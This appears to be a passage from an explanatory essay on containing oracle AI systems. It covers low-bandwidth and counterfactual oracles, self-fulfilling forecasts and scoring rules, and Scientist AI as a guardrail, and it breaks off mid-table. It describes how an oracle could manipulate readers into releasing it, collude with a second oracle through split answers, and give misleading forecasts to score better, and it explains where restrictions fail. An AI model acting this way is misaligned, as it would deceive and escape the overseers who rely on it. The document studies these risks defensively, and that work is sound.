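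None of this shows that an oracle would try to manipulate anyone. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people chose the view that the AI should promote and gave it a strategy, whereas the decision model concerns a system that selects its own target. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) distinguishes propensity, which is how often a model uses manipulative cues, from efficacy, which is how far people's beliefs or behaviour change compared with a control group. It reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. A high efficacy score doesn't show whether a model would manipulate people unprompted. Even counting manipulative cues would miss a true, polite answer that the system selected for its consequences.

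Overseers also differ from survey participants in ways that make them harder to persuade in some respects and easier in others. An overseer knows that the writer is a machine, can spend a week on an answer and can consult a specialist. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue, compared with 7.0 among those who knew less. But people consult an oracle about things they do not know, perhaps every day for years, and its earlier answers may determine what other evidence they look for. Moving a stranger several points on a policy scale is also much easier than getting an operator to break a security rule. The experiments support only the weaker premise that text can change the beliefs and actions of people who cannot tell its true claims from its false ones.

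### Restricting questions and answers

An operator can begin with narrower questions, such as "Which of these 40 catalysts gives the highest yield at 200 degrees?" instead of "How should the country make its fertiliser?" The answer to the first leaves almost no room for argument, and a mistake wastes one experiment. The oracle probably also learns less about the people asking, though Armstrong warns that they cannot measure how much they reveal, because a better reasoner may draw conclusions from a question that would never occur to them. For the same reason, he expects little from restricting the oracle's information. Narrow questions also require people to divide the original problem into parts, and the answers may add up to a plan that nobody has examined as a whole.

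People can test some answers before relying on them, as with the cancer protein in Yudkowsky's example. Armstrong worries about a technology that works as promised but has a harmful feature no test reveals, since tests find only the faults they are designed to detect. It therefore also helps if people can reverse what they have done, for example by withdrawing a drug from a hospital, which isn't possible with an organism that spreads by itself.

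Reversing a change of mind is harder, although Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasive effects faded over time, which suggests that a delay between reading an answer and acting on it would weaken the answer's influence. They took no measurements between the first day and the fifth month, so an ethics committee can't tell from their results whether a week is long enough.

Checking every answer could take more time than the oracle saves. Armstrong proposes asking only questions that people could eventually answer for themselves and testing a random sample in depth. The operators should draw the sample after the oracle has answered, so that it cannot treat the tested questions differently. If 1,000 sampled answers all prove correct, the operators can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 0.3 per cent of the oracle's answers are wrong. This would expose an oracle that is often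 wrong, but one that gives a million honest answers and one harmful one would very probably pass, because a sample of 1,000 has only about a one-in-1,000 chance of including the harmful answer. The method also excludes questions that people could never answer without help, and answering those is a large part of the reason for building a superhuman oracle.

Armstrong suggests limiting the oracle to "yes", "no" and "undetermined", which would make it much slower to persuade anyone. But operators can undo this restriction by asking enough questions. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so someone who wants a computer program could ask for it one binary digit at a time, and after 8,000 questions would have 1,000 bytes of code that nobody had approved. A single short answer can also matter, for example if a "no" about a vaccine's prospects ends a research programme.

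Resetting the oracle after each session prevents it from building on earlier conversations, and Armstrong ranks this above restricting its information. Resetting does not protect against harm done within one session. The reader still remembers earlier answers, and the oracle may learn of them again if operators load recent news into its information store. Because the oracle starts every session in the same state, it could in principle arrive at the same long plan each time and carry out the next step without remembering the previous ones.

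Operators can also put the same question to several oracles that have no contact with each other. A lie will pass unnoticed only if every oracle tells the same one, which gives each a reason to be truthful. Armstrong thinks this works best when the oracles are quite different and do not know each other's aims. Oracles that learned from the same data may share errors, in which case their agreement is weak evidence.

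Comparing oracles' answers also works poorly when the answers are very short. A yes-or-no question has only one false answer, so two lying oracles will always agree. With 1,024 possible answers, 1,023 of them false, two oracles that each picked a lie at random would agree only about once in 1,000 questions.

### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke combine several of these restrictions in the low-bandwidth oracle, which has to choose its answer from a list. People write the list and make sure that no answer on it could lead to the oracle's release. An answer that led to release would still earn the highest reward, but the oracle can't give it because it isn't on the list. The shortest useful list is "yes" and "no". For a longer list, the designers might estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones. Their other design, the counterfactual oracle,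 can give long answers because it earns a reward only when nobody reads them.

The list settles part of the question, and the reward settles the rest. For example, the list might name companies on a stock exchange, with the implied question of which company's shares will do best over the next week. The reward could be

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1)

where |L| is the number of companies and r(o) is the final rank of the company that the oracle named. With five companies, naming the best performer earns 1, the third-best earns 0.5 and the worst earns 0. The operators read the answer, act on it if they wish, wait a week, pay the reward and end the session. They need not even write the rule down, if the oracle is intelligent enough to work out what they will reward.

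The oracle must pursue only the reward for its next answer. If it also pursued reward from later sessions, it could give a series of answers that were individually harmless but led to its release when combined. Armstrong and O'Rourke call a reward limited to one answer "episodic". Such a reward is easy to write, but training with it doesn't guarantee a system that pursues only that reward. If the trained system also pursues reward from later sessions, the argument for its safety no longer holds.

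People always read a low-bandwidth oracle's answer, so the answer may affect the result. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that are "top answer preserving", meaning that the best answer stays the best after people hear it. In symbols, with ∅ for a blank answer,

argmax E(R(o′) | o = ∅) = argmax E(R(o′))

where o′ ranges over the list. The left side picks out the answer that would score best if the oracle had said nothing, and the right side picks out the answer that scores best when people do hear the oracle.

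Suppose that, without any announcement, investors can expect company A's shares to rise by 5 per cent, B's by 4 per cent and C's by 1 per cent. When the oracle names a company, people buy its shares and push the price up further. The table shows how the named company would then perform and where it would rank.

| Extra rise for the named company | Oracle names A | Oracle names B | Oracle names C |
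|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 5.5%, first | 4.5%, second | 1.5%, third |
| 2 points | 7%, first | 6%, first | 3%, third |
| 6 points | 11%, first | 10%, first | 7%, first |

If the extra rise is small, the oracle earns the full reward only by naming A, so it gives the answer it would have given if nobody were listening. If the extra rise is 2 points, naming B earns as much as naming A. At 6 points, naming any company earns the full reward. Investors then learn nothing about the companies from the answer, and the oracle in effect decides which one will do best. Since the reward no longer favours any answer, something else will determine which company the oracle names.

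### Ten bits from two oracles

An oracle's permitted messages may be too short to answer the question. Armstrong and O'Rourke suppose that the operators are confident any 5-bit message is safe, but have a question with 1,024 possible answers. Five bits can distinguish only 32 answers, and distinguishing 1,024 takes ten bits. The operators might be tempted to ask one oracle for the first five bits of the answer and a second oracle for the last five.

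The operators have then checked a list of 32 messages, but the two oracles can produce 32 × 32 = 1,024 combinations, which nobody has checked. Suppose that 01101 and 10010 are harmless separately but dangerous together. If the operators cannot judge either half until they have both, they have to reward the two oracles together. The first oracle can then give 01101, expecting that the second will give 10010 and that both will benefit from the release that follows. They may not need to communicate if each can predict what the other will do.

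The split is much safer when the operators can verify the first half of the answer, reward the first oracle and shut it down before they start the second. Whether they can depends on how they have arranged the answers. Suppose the 1,024 answers are chemical compounds. If the operators numbered them at random, the first five digits identify a block of 32 unrelated compounds. They would have to test all 32 to confirm the block, and would then have no use for the second oracle. If they instead sorted the compounds into 32 chemical families, the first oracle can name a family, and testing one or two members may show whether that family acts on the disease. The first oracle is then rewarded for being right about the family and gains nothing from supplying half of a dangerous message.

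The second oracle still chooses among 32 ways of completing the answer, one of which might be dangerous. The operators can guard against this by listing the 32 compounds in the chosen family and checking each before they ask the second question. In total they check 32 families and 32 compounds instead of all 1,024 compounds.

Oracles with unrelated questions can also interfere with each other. In 2019, Armstrong offered $1,000 in prizes for good questions to put to an oracle. *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* includes an award to a reader who found the "bucket chain" flaw, which arises when oracles' prediction periods overlap. Suppose one oracle's period runs from January to March, the next from February to April, and a third from March to May. The third can shape the world in which the second earns its reward, and the second can do the same for the first. An event in May can therefore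 influence an answer in January, even though each oracle predicts only a short way ahead. Operators can break the chain by leaving gaps between the periods, though they will get fewer answers.

### Questions worth asking

For many useful questions, nobody can tell afterwards whether the oracle gave the best answer. A foundation might ask the oracle which research project on a list is most likely to succeed, fund that project and see it do well, without learning whether another would have done better. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest also funding a project chosen at random from the list. The foundation has judges compare the two projects at the end, and rewards the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. The judges can use any standard, including personal taste. They should probably not know which project the oracle picked, because the oracle's reputation could influence their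 verdict.

A joint winner of the contest's low-bandwidth prize used the same method to criticise plans. People list possible objections to a plan, and the oracle picks one. They draw another at random, spend some time thinking about both, and judge which was more useful. This seems a good use of such an oracle, since a poor choice wastes only a little time and people still do the criticism themselves.

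The other winning entry proposed predicting crime, which needs more care. Police who go where the oracle predicts crime may prevent it, or may discover a crime they would otherwise have missed. In both cases the answer affects its own score, so the question could easily fail the test of preserving the top answer.

### Who vouches for the list

A low-bandwidth oracle is safe only if no answer on its list is dangerous. The people who write the list have to establish this before they ask the question, without relying on the oracle. A sensible test is to assume that a better-informed enemy will choose the answer, and to ask what would happen if the list's writers acted on the worst one.

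Suppose a hospital asks an oracle to pick from a list of 1,024 approved drugs. The worst choice might fail to help the patient or cause side effects, but doctors would know what to watch for. If the list contains 1,024 new molecules instead, one may do harm that appears only after ten years, and the oracle might be able to predict this when the chemists cannot. The answer is ten bits long in both cases. Limiting the answer's length protects people from being talked into something, but does much less to protect them from a dangerous entry on the list.

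The list also limits what the oracle can contribute. The oracle can save years of laboratory work by picking the right compound out of 1,024, but it cannot suggest one that the chemists left out. For harder problems, fewer people will be able to write a list that is likely to contain the right answer, and fewer still will be able to vouch for every entry. The operators may then be tempted to let the oracle write the list, which would remove the protection the list gives them.

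## When an answer changes what it predicts

An oracle that names a company may push up its share price, and many ordinary forecasts also affect the events they describe. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of research on such forecasts, gives the example of a navigation service that recommends the fastest route to so many drivers that the route becomes congested. Other forecasts are self-fulfilling, meaning that they come true, or become more accurate, because people read them. A well-known example is Moore's Law, the forecast that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling at a steady rate. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the chip industry used it as a baseline for planning research. Gordon Moore said that it had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies knew they would fall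 behind if they did not keep to the predicted rate.

Self-fulfilling predictions can be useful, as when Moore's Law helped an industry to coordinate. They are dangerous when a system is rewarded for accuracy and can choose which prediction to fulfil, as with the patient who was told that death was certain. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that predicts share prices and announces that a company's shares will be worth nothing in a week. If investors trust the system enough, the company may quickly go bankrupt, which makes the prediction correct.

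A forecast can be self-fulfilling even if the system that makes it does not aim to influence the outcome. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports an experiment in which people repeatedly chose between taking one box and taking two, while an AI predicted their choice. The participants did not know how the system made its predictions, and the predictions were never updated during the task. When the system consistently predicted that people would take two boxes, their behaviour shifted and its accuracy rose. When it consistently predicted one box, its accuracy stayed about the same. Someone who saw only the rising accuracy might have concluded that the system was learning to predict people's choices.

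### Fixed points

Let *p* be the probability an oracle announces for some event, and let *f(p)* be the probability of the event once people have read the announcement. The forecast is a fixed point if *f(p) = p*, which means it is still correct after people have read it.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, use the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. A high forecast leads readers to withdraw their money, which makes a run more likely. The formula for their reaction is

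f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The second term disappears when *p* is 10, 60 or 90 per cent, so each of these forecasts would be correct if the newspaper printed it. The newspaper's choice among them determines whether the bank will probably survive or probably fail.

The 60 per cent forecast is unstable. If the newspaper prints 75 per cent, the chance of a run becomes 77.2 per cent. If it then prints 77.2 per cent, the chance rises again, and further corrections approach 90 per cent. If the newspaper starts by printing 30 per cent, the chance becomes 24.6 per cent, and its corrections fall towards 10 per cent.

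Economists studied this problem long before anyone proposed an oracle AI. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) traces it to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that correct public predictions of social events were impossible. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, used a fixed-point theorem to show that a correct public prediction can exist if the public's reaction changes continuously with the forecast.

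If the reaction to a forecast changes abruptly at some value, there may be no fixed point. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example about Covid-19. The government imposes social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a large outbreak is above one half, and the outbreak happens only if there is no distancing. A forecast above one half therefore prevents the outbreak and any other forecast leads to one, so no published forecast can be correct.

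### What accuracy rewards

A proper scoring rule is a way of rewarding forecasts under which the best expected reward comes from stating one's true estimate. The usual example is the quadratic rule, which pays

S(F, o) = −(F − o)²

where *F* is the true value of the quantity and *o* is the oracle's answer. The best possible score is zero, and the penalty grows with the square of the error. If the answer has no effect on *F*, the expected score is

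E[S(F, o)] = −Var(F) − (E(F) − o)²

The variance, Var(F), measures how unpredictable *F* is. The oracle cannot change it, so it does best by making the second term zero, by answering with the expected value of *F*.

If the answer does affect *F*, the oracle can also improve its score by choosing an answer that reduces the variance, making the world easier to predict. For a yes-or-no event, *F* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and the variance is *f(p)(1 − f(p))*. It is greatest when the event has a 50 per cent chance and falls to zero when the event is certain or impossible. The table applies the quadratic rule to the bank.

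| Forecast of a run | Chance of a run after people read it | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | −0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | −0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | −0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | −0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | −0.054 |

An oracle gets the highest score by announcing that a run is certain. That forecast is 5.4 points too high, whereas the three fixed points are exactly right, but it scores best because it produces the most predictable result. An oracle that maximised this score would therefore give the most damaging forecast, even though its reward includes no term for harming banks.

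Other proper scoring rules have the same weakness. A rule is strictly proper if only the true estimate gets the best expected score. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any such rule, the best-scoring forecast can fail to be a fixed point. This can happen even when there is only one fixed point and people respond weakly to the forecast. Under fairly mild assumptions about how people react, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero.

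They also simulated 948 random situations with five possible outcomes. The straight-line distance between the best-scoring forecast and the probabilities it produced averaged 0.10. This shows that the error need not be tiny, but because the simulated reactions were simple linear functions, it doesn't indicate how large the error would be in a real market.

For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues found scoring rules that make the error as small as the operators like, if the operators know a limit on how strongly the forecast can affect the event. These rules must make accuracy far more valuable at some probabilities than at others. The researchers compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for forecasts near two-thirds and a few cents for forecasts near one-half. The rules also favour either the highest or the lowest fixed point, so an oracle might still pick 90 per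 cent for the bank. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) also found that strictly proper rules can reward a forecaster for manipulating yes-or-no events. Chan constructed a simple class of rules that does not reward manipulation in a model where the user can audit the forecaster.

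An accurate predictor will not necessarily exploit its influence. Developers usually train predictors on outcomes that are already settled, which gives the system no practice in changing them. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists ways the problem could still arise. A system might search through possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score. Developers or customers might keep the systems whose forecasts come true and discard the rest, which favours self-fulfilling forecasts even if nobody notices why they succeed. A system trained on historical data might behave differently once it can influence the world, and future developers might use training methods with different incentives.

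### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle, which earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer, works as follows.

1. The operators ask for a quantity *F*, such as a company's profit next quarter, and the oracle writes an answer *o*.
2. A random device decides whether to erase the answer. This "erasure event", *E*, has a small probability, such as one in 100, and the oracle must have no way to predict or influence it.
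3. If *E* does not happen, the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.
4. If *E* happens, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits until the true value of *F* is available, and pays the oracle *S(F, o)*.

The complete reward is

R = I_E · S(F, o)

where *I_E* is 1 if the erasure happens and 0 if it does not. With the quadratic rule, the expected reward is

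E[R] = P(E) × [−Var(F | E) − (E(F | E) − o)²]

The vertical bar means "given that". Nobody reads an erased answer, so it cannot change *F*, and the oracle can no longer influence the variance or the expected value. It does best by setting *o = E(F | E)*, the expected value of *F* given that nobody reads the answer. The probability of erasure multiplies the whole expression, so it does not affect which answer is best.

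Suppose the bank has a 30 per cent chance of a run if the newspaper prints no forecast. If the answer is erased before anyone reads it, an answer of 30 per cent has an expected score of −0.21, whereas an answer of 100 per cent has an expected score of −0.70. The panic that the second answer would cause among readers would not increase the oracle's reward, because the automatic system rewards the oracle only when nobody reads its answer. For the same reason, the oracle would gain no reward from a message that persuaded people to release it.

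The low-bandwidth oracle needs a short list of safe answers, but a counterfactual oracle can answer many questions at once, as long as the automatic system can score each one. Armstrong and O'Rourke add up the scores. They also show how to ask which of several results is most likely. The oracle names a result and gives its probability *o*. In an erased case, it receives 2*o* − *o*² if that result occurs and −*o*² if it does not. If the result's true probability is *q*, the oracle does best by setting *o = q*, which gives an expected score of *q*², so it scores highest by naming the most likely result. If three candidates have chances of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, the expected scores for naming them are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04.

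Everitt and colleagues check the incentive by drawing arrows from causes to effects. In their diagram of the share-price predictor, one arrow runs from the answer to the state of the world and another from the state of the world to the reward, so the system can raise its reward by changing the world. Ordinary supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples labelled with answers, lacks the first arrow. For the counterfactual oracle, they draw the world twice, once with readers and once without. The answer affects the world with readers, but the reward depends on the world without them, so no path runs from the answer through the real world to the reward.

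This argument depends on the diagram being complete. If a technician sometimes looks at the erased answers, or if the oracle can tamper with the automatic scoring, the diagram is missing a path. Armstrong and O'Rourke state that their safety argument requires a scoring system the oracle cannot manipulate.

### Twenty-six companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on a simulated market of 26 companies. The oracle was a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. It received a company's identity and predicted the company's profit.

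When an erasure occurred, company number *i* made a profit of 26 − *i*, so the first company made 25 and the last made nothing. When people read the forecast, investors and customers responded to it, and the profit became

actual profit = 0.7 × undisturbed profit + 0.6 × forecast

The twentieth company has an undisturbed profit of 6. The counterfactual oracle should therefore answer 6, but once people have read this answer, the company makes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. A self-consistent forecast *x* satisfies *x* = 4.2 + 0.6*x*, which gives 10.5, so the company would make 10.5 if the oracle announced 10.5.

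The network learned only from erased cases. Its error in those cases fell to zero, as the theory predicts, but its error in the public cases did not. Under the formula, a perfect counterfactual answer that is made public is always followed by a profit 30 per cent higher than the forecast. If every company comes up equally often, the average squared error in public cases is therefore about 19. More training cannot reduce this error, because the oracle is rewarded only for accuracy in erased cases, where its answers are already perfect.

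The experiment shows that a network can learn the counterfactual answer from erased cases alone. It does not test safety against a manipulative system, because a small network that outputs one profit figure cannot persuade anyone to do anything. Each company also has only one self-consistent forecast, so there is no choice between a good result and a bad one.

### What the operators must do without

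The operators must be able to score erased answers automatically. This is easy for a share price, which a computer can look up, but harder for most questions that a hospital would ask. If doctors ask whether a treatment will work, they have to test it in the erased cases too, without knowing what the oracle said, so that the automatic system has a result to compare with the answer. The quality of the answers people read therefore depends on how carefully the erased cases are tested.

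The operators also must not ask another oracle the same question after an erasure. If the first oracle can foresee that they will, it will predict what happens when people read the second oracle's answer, instead of what happens when they have no answer. In symbols, it reports *E(F | E₁)*, where only its own answer is erased, when the operators wanted *E(F | E₁, E₂)*, where both answers are. This rule may be difficult to keep. If a city asks about an approaching epidemic and the device erases the answer, officials have to manage without one just when they most want to ask again.

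Feedback is also scarce. If the operators erase one answer in 100, they need about 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scored answers. They can erase more often, but they lose more answers. A sensible compromise might be to train on unimportant questions, erasing most of the answers, and to erase less often afterwards.

When people do read an answer, the result already includes their reactions, which is a problem for operators who hope to learn faster from such answers. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies how well a predictor's results with existing users carry over to other people when both groups react to its predictions. In the paper's worst case, the existing users fulfil the predictions and the wider population does the opposite, so a company that relied on its record with current customers would be badly misled about new ones. The paper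 also finds a basic trade-off between changing the world with predictions and learning from it.

The last limitation, raised by Heitzig, is that the counterfactual answer assumes nobody reads it, so it describes the wrong world once somebody does. In the simulated market, a reader who knew the formula could work out that a predicted profit of 6 really means 7.8, but nobody has such a formula for a real market. If the reader then published the corrected figure, the simulated investors would respond to that too, and the profit would rise to 8.88.

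For warnings, people often want the counterfactual answer. Holtman (2021) points out in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* that when we ask an oracle to identify future risks, we would like people to act on its predictions and prove them wrong. In the simplified Covid-19 example, no public forecast can be correct, but the counterfactual oracle can easily answer that there will be an outbreak if no forecast is given. The government reads this, imposes distancing and prevents the outbreak.

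The oracle's reward does not depend on how readers react to its answer, but people still have to interpret the answer and decide what to do with it. A hospital manager might ask how many patients with influenza will arrive next month if nobody reads the forecast. She then has to judge for herself how many will arrive if she opens a vaccination clinic. She also has to consider who else should see the number. If a bank has a 70 per cent chance of a run without a forecast, the counterfactual oracle will correctly report 70 per cent, and printing that figure will raise the chance to 71.8 per cent. The oracle gets no reward for the increase, but the depositors still face the higher risk. It might be better to show the forecast to the bank's regulator and keep it out of the newspaper.

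### Erasing answers only in the machine's model

Holtman proposes a version that never erases a real answer, so the officials facing an epidemic would still get one. The oracle first learns a model of the world from its observations. It then uses the model to predict what would happen if people saw a blank screen, and displays the answer that would score best in that imagined world.

The drawback of Holtman's design is that the oracle has to predict a situation it never observes. Armstrong and O'Rourke's design occasionally erases the answer, so the oracle can learn what happens when people don't have one. Holtman's oracle has no records of such cases, but he suggests that it could learn from occasions when people asked about something else. A hospital learns nothing about influenza from an answer about the price of copper, so the oracle can treat that occasion as one with no answer about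 influenza. This would work less well for a forecast that people receive every week, since last week's answer probably still affects what they do. And because there are no real erasures, the operators have no direct way to check whether the model correctly predicts what would happen without an answer.

A second oracle also remains a problem. If people in the imagined world respond to a blank screen by consulting another oracle, the first oracle's answer will include the effects of the second oracle's advice.

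### Forecasts for each decision

Another approach is to make the reader's reaction part of the question. In the Covid-19 example, the oracle could forecast what happens with social distancing and what happens without it. Both forecasts can be correct, whatever the government decides after reading them. Boeken and colleagues show that this works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the decision that the question mentions. If the forecast of an outbreak without distancing frightens people into staying at home regardless of government policy, it may still prevent the outbreak.

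Conditional forecasts suit a human in the loop, who can compare the options and choose one. However, they give the oracle a new incentive to mislead, because people see only the result of the option they choose. Hudson explains this with an example from Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, adapted here to a doctor choosing between two treatments. The first succeeds half the time and the second a quarter of the time. The doctor picks whichever treatment has the better forecast, and the oracle's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual result.

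If the oracle is honest, the doctor picks the first treatment and the oracle's expected score is −0.69. If it claims that the first treatment succeeds only 20 per cent of the time, the doctor picks the second, and the expected score rises to −0.56. The second treatment is worse for the patient, but its outcome is easier to predict because it fails 75 per cent of the time, while the first fails half the time. The oracle isn't penalised for the false forecast, since the doctor never tries the first treatment. Othman and Sandholm proved that, with one forecaster, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this kind of problem when the decision-maker always takes the option that looks best.

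Hudson's solution is to use at least two predictors and reward each one with its own score minus the average score of the others. A more predictable treatment raises every predictor's score equally, so none gains from steering the doctor towards it. Lying also lets an honest rival score higher. Suppose one predictor forecasts that the first treatment succeeds 20 per cent of the time and the other puts it at 50 per cent. If the doctor goes by the more favourable forecast for each treatment, she will pick the first, and the honest predictor will outscore the liar.

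In a toy environment, Hudson found that systems trained in this way did not learn to influence the result. Systems that had already learned to do so stopped faster under this training than under training that merely no longer rewarded it. The main proofs assume that all the predictors have the true probabilities, which is a strong assumption because predictors may share errors, just as several oracles can.

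Boeken and colleagues instead consider how to stop rewarding predictability itself. The variance term in the quadratic rule made a guaranteed bank run attractive, so the operators would like to reward only a small gap between *p* and *f(p)*. They cannot observe *f(p)*, only whether the event happened, but they may be able to estimate the gap without bias. For example, suppose the same forecast applies to two independent cases with results *y₁* and *y₂*, each 0 or 1. The product *(p − y₁)(p − y₂)* equals *(p − f(p))²* on average, with no variance term. A hospital could do this with pairs of similar patients, but a newspaper forecasting the fate of one bank could not, because it has only one result.

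### Choosing among correct forecasts

With this kind of score, the oracle does equally well at all three fixed points for the bank. Causing a run no longer raises its score, but doesn't lower it either, so something else has to determine whether it predicts 10 or 90 per cent.

One possibility is to let the training process settle it. Perdomo and colleagues, who introduced the term "performative prediction" in 2020, distinguished between two kinds of solution. A "performatively optimal" predictor gets the best score when its own influence counts, as the forecast of a certain run does. A "performatively stable" predictor is the best response to the results it produces, so retraining it on them would not change it. In the forecasting problem that Oesterheld and colleagues study, with a strictly proper scoring rule, the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points. Retraining can reach one by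 repeatedly treating the latest results as given and correcting the forecast, as the newspaper did above. This procedure does not favour the more predictable outcome, but it does not protect the depositors, because the result depends on the first forecast. A first forecast of 59 per cent leads to a healthy bank, and one of 61 per cent leads to a probable run.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose leaving the choice to separate code with written criteria that people can audit. The predictor estimates what would follow from each possible announcement, and the code then selects an announcement, for instance by preferring the safer fixed point. If no fixed point exists, the code can select the forecast closest to one. The safer choice is obvious for the bank, but people will disagree about which result of an election or a wage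 negotiation is better, so whoever writes the criteria will in effect take a side.

Heitzig wants to remove the oracle's choice between self-fulfilling forecasts. He imagines a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that her investors will also read the answer. Forecasts of 10, 80 and 90 per cent would each prove correct if the oracle gave them, so an oracle that reports only one is making a decision about her company. Heitzig's oracle instead uses a fixed mathematical rule to report a range of probabilities. Roughly, the rule selects the smallest range that stays correct however readers narrow it down. Under certain assumptions about how people react, one end of the range is the probability without any forecast. The other is the fixed point reached by starting there and repeatedly correcting the forecast for readers' reactions. If the startup would have a 40 per cent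 chance without a forecast, the corrections lead down to 10 per cent, and the oracle reports "10 to 40 per cent".

This answer leaves out 80 and 90 per cent, although either would have come true if the oracle had announced it. Heitzig offers a second rule that includes every fixed point, which here gives "10 to 90 per cent", and he leaves open which rule is better. The first gives the founder a narrower answer, but she wouldn't learn from it that her investors' confidence could save the company. She would learn this from the second, but its range is too wide to help her much in judging how likely she is to succeed.

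## Predictors without goals of their own

The designers of the counterfactual oracle assumed that it would pursue a reward, and arranged the reward so that manipulating readers would not increase it. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to build a predictor that has no goals. It would estimate how likely events are, including any harm its own answers might do, but would not prefer one outcome to another. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls this design Scientist AI. In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit research organisation in Montreal, to develop it. LawZero began with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a Canadian press report.

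### Theories and probabilities

One part of Scientist AI forms theories to explain the data, and another part uses the theories to answer questions. Several theories usually fit the same data, so the second part weights each theory's prediction by its plausibility. Suppose a hospital asks whether a compound will shrink a tumour. One theory, with a plausibility of 60 per cent, predicts a 90 per cent chance that it will, and a rival theory, with a plausibility of 40 per cent, predicts a 20 per cent chance. The answer is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 62 per cent. A system that kept only the more plausible theory would report 90 per cent, and the doctors wouldn't learn how much doubt there was.

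The doctors can also look for an experiment for which the two theories predict different results, since the outcome will count against one of them. Bengio and colleagues claim more generally that people can use probabilistic predictions to design experiments, and that scientific discovery therefore does not need an agent.

They also claim that Scientist AI becomes safer with more computing power. Its training objective has a single best solution, which is to report the probabilities that the data and the starting assumptions justify, and more computation brings the system closer to it. Even the best solution can be wrong, though. If the compound damages the liver but nothing in the data suggests this, a predictor that reports exactly those probabilities will still underestimate the danger.

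### Claims and facts

Much of what a machine can learn comes from text that people wrote to persuade, please or sell. A system that learns to continue such text may also learn to reproduce the aims behind it. In their 2026 safety case for Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues propose rewriting the data before training, a step they call contextualisation. For example, a Flat Earth Society statement that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward becomes a record that the society made this statement in 2025. The record is true even though the claim is false, and the system treats the claim as a separate hypothesis, which the rest of the data hardly supports. Only direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven statements enter the data as facts.

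A hospital can then ask separately whether a drug is safe and whether its manufacturer will say so. Outside mathematics and formal science, however, nearly all the records are claims, so the system has to learn about facts indirectly, by working out which facts would best explain what people said. Bengio and colleagues assume that this skill will carry over to subjects with few direct measurements, and acknowledge that this needs testing. They also set out what contextualisation must achieve, but do not give a finished algorithm for it.

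### Training that ignores consequences

Developers of Scientist AI may correct a predictor when it disagrees with what a fixed set of data supports, but they may not reward it for what happens after people read its answers. Bengio and colleagues call this "consequence-invariant" training. It also forbids choosing between two versions based on which made better forecasts in use, because that could favour self-fulfilling predictions. The predictor can still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers.

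Training might still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. The safety case limits the probability of this with a short formula:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

Here a predictor is dangerous if using it, even behind a safety check, would raise the risk of a specified harm by more than the designers allow. If randomly initialised predictors are sorted into groups with similar training error, *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

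The formula is simple algebra, so the argument depends on whether *C* and *R* are small. Bengio and colleagues expect *C* to be small because nothing in the training rewards harmful results. They expect *R* to be small because serious harm would take many errors in the same direction. In their example, a mental-health chatbot would cause such harm only if its safety check wrongly approved 100 critical replies to each of 100 users. If each error had a one in 100 chance and the errors were independent, the chance of all 10,000 errors would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

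This figure is only an illustration, and the formula does not assume that the errors are independent. A single fault could cause all 10,000 errors, for example if the predictor consistently underestimated harms that build up slowly. Nobody can compute *C* or *R* directly. Finding many dangerous predictors would refute the claim that *R* is small, but finding none would not prove it. The argument does not cover mistakes due to missing data, misuse by people, or interactions between several predictors.

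### Blocking an agent's actions

Bengio and colleagues propose using Scientist AI as a guardrail for other systems. An agent proposes an action, the predictor estimates the probability that it will cause harm, and a separate program blocks the action if the estimate is above a threshold.

*AI Safety* (2026) presents Scientist AI as one part of a wider safety system and mentions an agent that proposes a software patch. Suppose the patch is for a hospital's drug pumps, and the hospital blocks any action with more than a 5 per cent chance of harming a patient. The predictor has three theories about what the patch will do.

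| Theory | Plausibility | Chance of harm under the theory | Plausibility × chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
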